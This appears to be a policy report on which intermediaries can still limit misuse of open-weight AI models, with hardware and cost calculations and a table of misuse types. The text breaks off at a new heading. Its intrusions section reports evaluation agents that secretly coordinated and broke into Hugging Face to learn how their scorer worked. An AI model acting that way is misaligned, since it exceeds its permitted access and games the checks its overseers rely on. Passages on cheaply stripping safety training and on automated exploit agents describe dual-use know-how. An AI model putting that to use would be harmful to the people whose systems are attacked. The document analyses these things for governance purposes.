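# Distribution and deployment chokepoints for AI models that anyone can train

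## What is left to control when anyone can train a capable model?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a chokepoint is an intermediary that much of an activity passes through and that can monitor or refuse it. For AI models, possible chokepoints include companies that rent out computing power, websites that host model files, app stores, payment companies, and businesses that deploy a model and are legally responsible for its use. They matter most when controls on making models fail, and many rules so far have targeted that stage. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites American export controls on advanced chips and the EU's AI Act, which treats a model as a possible systemic risk once its training has taken 10^25 arithmetic operations. Both measures rest on the assumption that capable models are expensive to make and that few can make them. If that assumption fails,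 the remaining question is who can stop a model, or some use of it, after it exists.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to a user's input. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text or images, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over and over. For the largest models, this takes thousands of processors weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and a text model produces its answer one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Each answer costs very little, but the total grows with the number of answers. Fine-tuning trains existing weights further on a small set of examples to change what the model does, at a small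 fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the term from "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can run and alter it with the weights alone. These models are not far behind the best closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

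A developer has a good deal of control over a model that runs only on its own servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, and AISI describes the loss of control as permanent. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them once they are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Licences do not make up for this loss. Meta's licence terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recall that Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

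Altering a model can be very cheap. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten hostile examples. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and spent less than 20 cents. Gomes rightly concludes that the weakness is not unique to open weights. But OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer submits and close the account, while nobody has that control over a model stored on someone else's disk.

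### How control over training fails

The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell because processors doubled the computation they deliver per dollar roughly every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Over four years, these rates together would cut the cost about 160-fold, not far from the actual 200-fold fall. The evidence for language models was thinner at the time. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

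Pilz and colleagues write the relation as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where an investment of i dollars buys a quantity of computation f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day, f_a, turn that computation into performance p. Both functions rise over time. Hold performance fixed, and the money needed to reach it falls, so that more actors can get there; this is the access effect. Hold the money fixed, and performance rises. This is the performance effect, and it lets the largest spenders reach further than anyone has before. The pair of terms comes from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who applied them to training data where the later paper applies them to computation.

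Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a given level of performance. The largest investor reaches it first, a mid-sized company later, and an individual last, by which time the largest investor is well beyond it. Oversight of the largest training runs would therefore catch most new dangers early, but would contain them only until the access effect brings the capability within reach of smaller actors. The paper does not estimate how long that takes, because its curves are conceptual, not measured. Its basic model also assumes that actors use only models they have trained themselves, which no longer holds once a model's weights are published. An individual then has the capability on the day of release, without waiting for training to get cheaper, and needs only the means to run the model.

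Those means are shrinking too. Puri analyzed public leaderboard results for more than 5,000 models and found that the model size needed for a given middling score had dropped about tenfold in a year. He concedes that high scores on such tests may overstate usefulness. The Llama models in his data stop at version 3.3, so the year he measured is not recent.

A third way around control over training is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one without needing the stronger model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and the same announcement calls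 distillation a common and legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. Fortune (2026) also pointed to the blurred line between this sort of extraction and standard industry practice. Whether or not the accusation is fair, when a company sells public access to a closed model, others can use the outputs to copy part of the capability it paid to train.

Pilz and colleagues built their model for training, but the two effects also apply to inference, where they have different consequences. The access effect lets more and more people run a single copy. Gomes quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But Pilz and colleagues note that an actor's computing power also determines how many copies of a model it can run, so whoever controls large clusters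 can still limit large-scale deployment even when no one can control training. They suggest that big cloud providers verify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down a harmful model quickly. Regulators therefore keep some control over abuses that require thousands of copies, but may have none over those that need only one.

### From the weights to a harm

Suppose a developer releases an image model by uploading its weights to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes hubs as the common channel of release. Someone downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and uploads the altered version to the hub, which has now handled both versions.

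A second person wants to make money from the altered model. To serve many customers, this person rents GPUs (the processors on which most AI runs) from a host, or pays a service that runs the model and charges by use. An app store lists the resulting app, and a payment company processes the customers' payments. The seller is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use, and the one a court would look for first. The last person in this chain is the customer, who uploads a picture of a classmate. Such businesses exist and are known as nudify services. Puri notes that the original DeepNude app ran on a variant of pix2pix, a model light enough for accessible hardware, and that clones of the app still exist.

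Lawful products reach the public through the same channels as abusive ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes a chain in which a general model feeds a partner's service, such as translation, which reaches the public inside a larger application. Every intermediary in such a chain handles far more than abuse and has to distinguish abusive uses from lawful ones.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. They observe that these groups help one another, as when a capable group strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download. Removing that upload might keep the modified model from many people, provided that copies have not already spread. But a user with a good enough computer can bypass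 most of the distribution chain through local execution, which means running the model on one's own hardware. This requires the hub only once, for the download. After that, the user is also the deployer, and no host, app store or payment is involved.

### Four questions and a formula

Anyone who proposes to use one of these intermediaries as a lever should be able to answer the following.

1. What share of the harmful use passes through it?
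2. What can the intermediary see of that use?
3. May it act on what it sees?
4. Where do the users go whom it turns away?

A payment company may know a merchant's name and turnover without seeing an image, while a hub can examine a file but cannot see how people use it at home. Whether a company can act depends on contract and law as much as on its willingness. Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite this case to show that cloud companies have refused customers before. The last question is about displacement, which is the continuation of a blocked activity by another route.

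The answers combine in a rough formula:

reduction in harm = share passing through × share caught × (1 − share displaced).

The share of abuse an intermediary catches depends on what it can see and what it is allowed to do. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 of every 100 harmful uses pass through hosting companies, which block half of them, and that 70% of the blocked uses resume elsewhere. The hosts block 40 uses, but 28 of those resume, so harmful use falls by 12% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3).

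Perfect detection would double the result to 0.24. Halving displacement to 35%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 0.26. An intermediary that publicizes how many accounts it has closed is therefore reporting only on detection, which may matter less than displacement.

The formula weights all uses equally, although some are more harmful than others. If one of the hundred uses does half the total damage, and the person behind it is skilled enough to move elsewhere, the twelve uses that stopped account for about 6% of the harm. This is the more likely case, because the people most able to do serious damage are probably also the most able to find another host. The formula also leaves out the benefits of delay and of extra costs for those who move, as well as the harm to lawful customers whom an intermediary blocks by mistake.

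### Encryption or centrifuges?

Some would say these controls are pointless because nobody can control something that anyone can copy. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Inspectors can trace centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because they are physical objects, but encryption is code, and the American attempt to restrict its export in the 1990s failed. He would therefore control the chips instead. A tamper-resistant module in each new AI chip would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered hardware so that nobody could secretly copy them, and report at intervals to an oversight body. Chips that missed a check would run with reduced function.

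Gomes argues that governance can extend beyond hardware. He assigns roles to hosting platforms, software safeguards and liability law, and holds that no single layer is sufficient. He objects to restrictions that offer users no supervised alternative, because he expects them to drive users to places that nobody monitors.

His evidence for this displacement is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, the more than two million public models on Hugging Face, and a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These facts make evasion plausible, and in the smuggling case certain, but none of them measures the share of blocked users who carried on, which the formula needs. The smuggling also weakens the case for his own remedy, which relies on controlling chips.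 He concedes that existing chips would run for years without the module, and that governments could use such controls against computing they merely dislike. His proposed rules would also miss small models run on laptops unless laptops carried the module too, although he names small, locally run models as a growing part of the risk.

Tse and colleagues write that after release, customer checks and monitoring of use shift to distribution platforms and deployers, which are "the main remaining levers", citing AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models and stands to gain if duties fall on others, although the framework also asks developers to filter dangerous material out of training data and to release in stages. The framework makes modest claims about what platforms can do.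 Restrictions on use do not reliably survive when someone uploads an altered version of a model, and people can defeat the techniques for tracing a model's ancestry with some effort.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also argues that rules for AI systems, companies, agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) and cloud providers can lower the chance of harm but not remove it. It proposes adding protection where the harm would occur. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may catch a would-be poisoner regardless of which model gave the advice.

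The two camps are partly talking about different things. The comparison with encryption is about the model file, and in that respect it is hard to fault. Hosts, app stores and payment companies deal with what people do with the file. An encryption program runs on any computer at negligible cost, so once people had copies, there was little left to withhold from them. A large model needs expensive processors every time it runs, and a business built on one needs customers and a way to take their money. To that extent, AI models are still somewhat like centrifuges, but the resemblance weakens with every model that shrinks enough to run on a machine people already own.

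## What hardware does it take to run a model?

Whether a model will run on a machine someone already owns depends mainly on how much memory the machine has and how fast that memory can pass data to the processor. For a single user, the processor's calculating power usually matters less than either.

### Memory and speed

To run a model, a computer first copies the weights from disk into memory, where they stay while the program runs. It splits the user's question into tokens and processes them together. For each token of the answer, the processor then reads the weights from memory, combines them with numbers that represent the text so far, and calculates a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens and adds it to the text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the weights. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li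 and Widder, 2026) explains that in much local use, moving the weights to the processor limits speed more than the arithmetic does.

Two rough formulas follow from this:

memory needed in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

top speed for one user ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights file, and eight bits make a byte. Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in an ordinary ("dense") model means all of them.

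Take a dense model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. It needs about 16 GB of memory. If the memory delivers 1,000 GB per second, roughly the figure for a high-end gaming card, the processor can go through the weights about 62 times a second, so the model produces at most about 62 tokens a second. (Some software beats this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in a single pass.)

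Real systems need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. The French developer Mistral lists 297 GB at 16 bits and 75 GB at 4 bits for its 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, about a fifth more than the calculated 246 and 61.5 GB. Measured speeds also fit the speed formula reasonably well. *The LLM Time Machine*, a privately published set of measurements from one 128 GB Apple laptop, recorded 8 tokens a second for a 72-billion-parameter model and 22 for a 27-billion-parameter one, both at about 4 bits. The larger model, with 2.7 times the weights, ran 2.7 times slower. Even the slower speed is about six words a second, faster than most people read.

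### Quantization and llama.cpp

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, the 32-billion-parameter model would take 64 GB, twice the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and raises speed in the same proportion. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software usually divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. To account for these scaling factors, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model instead of 0.5. The rounding reduces quality somewhat, and Epoch warns that more extreme compression reduces it much more.

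Quantization helped bring language models to ordinary computers in 2023. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of open-weight models, but its software was written for Nvidia GPUs, and a powerful enough card cost at least $1,599. In March, Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program that ran the same models on a computer's main processor and ordinary memory. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 GB. On a computer whose memory delivers 50 GB per second, the formula gives a maximum of about 14 tokens per second.

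The program loads the weights, manages memory and does the calculations, and popular desktop applications such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. By March 2026, according to Lee and colleagues, it supported 17 types of hardware backend, including ones for chips from Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm. Among the files labelled for particular hardware, the Nvidia version made up about a quarter of downloads, although downloads are only a rough guide to use. A control built into one company's chips would therefore miss many of the machines that can run models.

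Lee and colleagues argue that local execution has moved control to chip makers, model distributors and the program's core maintainers, who joined the model hub Hugging Face in February 2026. These parties influence which new models and devices the program will support, but their influence is mostly over future versions. Someone who already has a working copy of the program and a compatible weights file can keep using both without them.

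### Models that use only part of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral published on 29 October 2026, has about a trillion parameters. For each token, it uses four of its 128 experts plus one shared expert. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, citing Mistral's documentation, reports that about 52 billion parameters are active.

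The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model takes about 500 GB, roughly the combined memory of sixteen 32 GB gaming cards, but each token requires reading only about 26 GB. The table applies the two formulas to this model and three dense ones, ignoring all overheads.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits | Top speed at 1,000 GB per second |
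|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 286 tokens/s |
| 32 billion parameters | 64 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 62 tokens/s |
| Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) | 246 GB | 61.5 GB | 61.5 GB | 16 tokens/s |
| Mistral Large 4 (about 1 trillion, 52 billion active) | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 26 GB | 38 tokens/s |

So Mistral Large 4 could run faster than its much smaller predecessor on memory of the same speed, but it needs eight times as much memory. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs, which requires a server. Someone with less hardware can keep part of a model in slower main memory or split it across several home computers, but either choice usually slows the model a lot.

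### The memory that a conversation takes

Besides the weights, memory has to hold the KV cache (for "keys and values"), which stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that the program doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new one. The cache grows with the context, meaning all the text the model is working with. The processor has to read the cache as well as the weights, so long conversations run more slowly as well as taking up more memory.

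Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits on one gaming card with a context of 8,000 tokens. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory (a gibibyte, or GiB, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). A 27-billion-parameter model nearly fills the card, using 13.6 GiB for its weights, 6.6 GiB for the cache and 2 GiB for other needs. On the same assumptions, the newer RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

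Those limits shrink quickly as the text gets longer. Epoch notes that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can average 20,000 tokens of output, and that the cache would then take 15 GiB. By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Better design can reduce the cache. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page with a hardware calculator, puts the cache of that very large model at 352 KB per token, less than half of what Epoch assumes for models that fit on a gaming card. A conversation that used the full context of 256,000 tokens would still need about 90 GB for the cache alone.

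### Why a data centre is cheaper per token

A machine has to read all the active weights to produce a token for one person, but it can use the same reading to produce tokens for many people at once, which engineers call batching. If fifty people use the 32-billion-parameter model at the same time, the processor fetches a portion of the weights and applies it to all fifty conversations before fetching the next portion. Each pass through the 16 GB then produces fifty tokens, so 62 passes a second produce about 3,100. The machine costs nearly the same to run, so the cost per token falls to about a fiftieth of what it was with one user.

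The saving stops growing once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and memory limits it too, because every conversation needs its own cache. At 6.6 GiB each, fifty caches would take 330 GiB, about twenty times as much as the weights. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because different conversations use different experts, and a small batch may read a large part of the model for only a few tokens. A home user has neither the memory for large batches nor enough simultaneous conversations to fill them. The owner of a gaming card also pays for the hours when it sits idle, whereas a hosting company can use those hours to serve other customers.

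Agents increase the advantage of large operators. An agent goes back to the same long context at every step, and a data centre can cache the results and reuse them. To do this, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, operators must send each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache, and move caches efficiently between fast and slow memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, presumably because of better memory, networks and software.

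Someone who switches from a hosting company to a home machine loses these savings. The loss hardly matters for a few hundred questions, but it could ruin a business that answers millions.

### More computation per question

The quality of an answer also depends on how much computation goes into it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same weights by running them for longer or more often. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times so that a person or program can pick the best attempt. Ansari writes that the cost is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run.

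Repeated attempts work best where checking an answer is easy, as with a program that either runs or crashes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), the chance of at least one success is 51% in fourteen attempts and 99.4% in a hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and more attempts don't help with a problem it can never solve. Extra attempts are also much less useful when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

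How long this takes depends on the hardware. At 62 tokens a second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, and a hundred attempts in a row take about nine hours. A company with a hundred such machines could run all hundred at once and finish in just over five minutes. For a single valuable problem, a home user can leave the computer running overnight. A thousand problems would take the same user about a year, so the same weights are more useful to people who can afford more processors.

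Ansari suggests that inference matters for rules based on training compute, because a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more computation during inference. He offers these figures as a possibility, not a measurement, and the ratio surely varies with the task.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found both the access effect and the performance effect in records of what it costs to run benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. The price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, but much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run.

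### How far behind are the models people can download?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months.

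Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-samplings of the data. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also estimates that the leading score rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. It adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

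Other measurements fall in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model at the time scored well above both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, at the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven.

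The open-weight models at the top of such rankings are mostly too large for a home computer. In its newest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions; 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning; and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that includes both. It was 12.4 months on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

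Home models have improved greatly since. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that runs on Apple's most expensive laptop and found that its score on a fixed benchmark had risen from about 10 to 47 by May 2026, with little change in the hardware. The frontier also advanced, so this does not show whether the gap narrowed. The 27-billion-parameter model in *The LLM Time Machine*, from April 2026, scored 86 on MMLU-Pro, a level that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached in March 2025 according to Epoch's data, which would make the lag about thirteen months. The comparison is crude because the scores may come from different testers and the leading models had by then bunched near the top of the scale.

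Epoch suspects that the lag in real use is somewhat longer than its estimate of six to twelve months, since developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of separate questions with known answers, and LMArena records which reply people prefer. None of the three tests whether a model can work through a long task with tools, recover from its errors and keep track of what it has done. Epoch's size limits also assume a context of 8,000 tokens, which an agent can use up early in a job. For long tasks, the owner of a gaming card has to choose a smaller model or accept a slower one, and Epoch's estimate doesn't account for either compromise.

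## Which harmful uses need many machines, and which need only one?

The limits of a gaming card hamper some kinds of misuse but not others, depending on how much inference the misuse needs, how capable the model must be, and what else the harm requires, such as skill, materials, online accounts or an audience. Companies that rent out processors have the most power over people who need more computing than they own. The more capable the model must be, the longer it takes before a downloadable one is good enough. Downloadable models vary widely, and Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Whichever model a person used, a seller, platform or bank may be able to refuse them the other things they need.

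The table sorts six kinds of misuse in this way. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Misuse | Computing | Model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Seconds or minutes on one card | Small image model | A photograph of the victim |
| Scam and phishing text | One card for thousands of messages a day | Small language model | Addresses, a way past spam filters, a way to collect money |
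| Influence operations | One card for short posts, more if agents also browse | Small or middling | Accounts that platforms don't close, an audience |
| Advice on biological weapons | Hours of one card's time, spread over weeks | Unknown, probably among the best | Laboratory skill, equipment, materials |
| Vulnerability research | Hours or days per target | Close to the best | A target that has not fixed the flaw |
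| Long intrusions by many agents | Dozens to thousands of processors | Close to the best | A way in, and slow or absent defenders |

### What one card can write in a day

The number of machines a project needs depends on its deadline as well as its size:

machines needed ≈ tokens needed ÷ (tokens per machine per day × days available)

Computing power does not limit the spread of mass text. A 32-billion-parameter model on one high-end gaming card can write up to 62 tokens a second, or about 5.4 million a day (62 × 86,400). That is about 10,000 messages of 500 tokens (about 375 words) each. Batching, or writing many messages at once, would raise the number. Based on Epoch AI's cache figures, a 500-token message takes up about 0.4 GiB. On a 32 GB card, the weights take 16 GB and other needs about 2 GB, which leaves room for a batch of roughly thirty messages. The card could then write up to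 300,000 messages a day.

A thousand agents running at once, each at the same speed, would generate 5.4 billion tokens a day. If they shared one card without batching, each would generate one token every 16 seconds. A data centre could run them on about twenty servers, assuming each has enough memory for fifty agents. Few people have twenty servers at home, but this would be a small order for a large cloud company.

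A harmful use needs fewer machines if the work can be spread over a longer time. Someone who posts propaganda for a year can do it with one machine. An attacker who wants to exploit a newly patched software flaw has to act before the victims install the patch, and may need many machines for a few hours.

### Images, scams and propaganda

Fake intimate images need the least computing power. A light image model like the one behind DeepNude is enough, and at an assumed ten seconds per picture, one graphics card can make more than 8,000 a day. Even one picture sent around a school can do the damage. Controlling access to computing power therefore gives no protection against someone who already has a suitable machine and knows how to use it. People who lack the machine or the skill depend on a nudify service, which in turn depends on the companies that serve it.

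Scammers need fluent text, which models far behind the frontier can write. They may also want research on each victim. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* describes how the Iranian group APT42 used Google's Gemini to research targets, invent convincing personas and adapt its material to local readers. If this takes 20,000 tokens per target, one GPU could work through about 270 people a day without batching. The scammer then has to get the messages delivered, which email providers can interfere with, and collect the money, which banks can interfere with.

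Influence operations need accounts more than they need text. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described a contractor who was building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through cloud phone farms, which are large banks of remotely controlled phones. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), language models simulated ordinary scrolling and browsing on each new account for a while before it posted any propaganda. Divided among 100,000 accounts, one graphics card's daily output is 54 tokens per account, enough for a post of about 40 words. Batching could increase that by up to thirty times. The simulated browsing would take more computation, since a model has to process the pages. Even so, the contractor had evidently put much of the effort into making the accounts look human, which social networks and phone-farm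 operators can obstruct more easily than a company that rents out GPUs.

### Finding flaws in software

Vulnerability research means searching software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Defenders do it too, to fix the flaws first. It needs only modest computing. AISI tests models on 70 short cyber tasks and allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which a gaming card could generate in about eleven hours. The hardest tasks usually require a human with ten years' experience. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite within the token limit.

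A better model may also need fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far fewer tokens to do so. OpenAI was testing its own product, with access that ordinary customers do not get.

For this kind of misuse, then, the main question is how soon a model that good can be downloaded. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven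 months earlier. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. In its internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The comparison stops at closed models from February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not make similar jumps on the same schedule. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, and could not complete the hardest levels of exploit development. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. The lag is even longer for home users.

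Criminals can use open and closed models together. Google's researchers found an exposed server with a program called exploit_agent, which drew on several commercial and local models. The program compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it. Help Net Security quotes Google as saying that this was the first time it had seen criminals automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". If the commercial providers cut off access to their models, the program could still use the local ones, which no company could cut off.

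### Intrusions by many agents

The best evidence of what large numbers of agents add comes from an accident. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

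METR concludes that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Having many agents also made rare discoveries more likely. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet, another was the first to run its own code on the company's servers, and hundreds built on these discoveries. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of making such a discovery (a made-up figure), a single agent would almost certainly fail, but there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeded.

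METR adds that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. OpenAI launched all the agents itself, so the incident is evidence of what hundreds of agents can do together, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider could assemble them.

AISI's prices give an idea of what an outsider would need. Its test range The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, so an attacker who ran 700 attempts of that size would use 70 billion tokens.

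| Where the 700 attempts run | Cost or time |
|---|---|
| One gaming card at 62 tokens a second | About 36 years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at $85 per attempt | $59,500 |
| GLM-5.2, at $46 per attempt | $32,200 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per attempt | $833 |

The 36-year figure is too high, because agents read much more than they write and a computer reads faster than it writes. But a tenth of that would still be more than three years. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did noticeably worse on this range than the other models. An ordinary criminal group could still find the money, but it would have more difficulty avoiding someone else's data centre.

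Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google called the cost of premium models and high-performance computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Some attackers avoid this cost through theft. Google's November findings include break-ins to cloud accounts that ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges in a day, enough for nearly 1,200 attempts at The Last Ones with Claude Opus. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese-linked group that attacked American medical facilities and hosted a local model in cloud systems it had broken into. Theft on this scale is a form of displacement, but the victim gets a large bill and the cloud company can see the load.

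Targets, too, can easily notice large automated attacks. Google found that current attack programs sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects them to become harder to spot.

Not every serious intrusion needs hundreds of agents, because a strong enough model can succeed in a single run. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run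 took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, which suggests that a weaker model may fail however many machines run it.

The conditions favoured the model because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, and he expects open-weight models of comparable ability during 2027. Such a model will probably be large enough to need a server. One server rented for a day is much harder to notice than a thousand agents, so if Haigh is right, hosting companies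 will be better able to limit how many networks an attacker can hit at once than to prevent an attack on one.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

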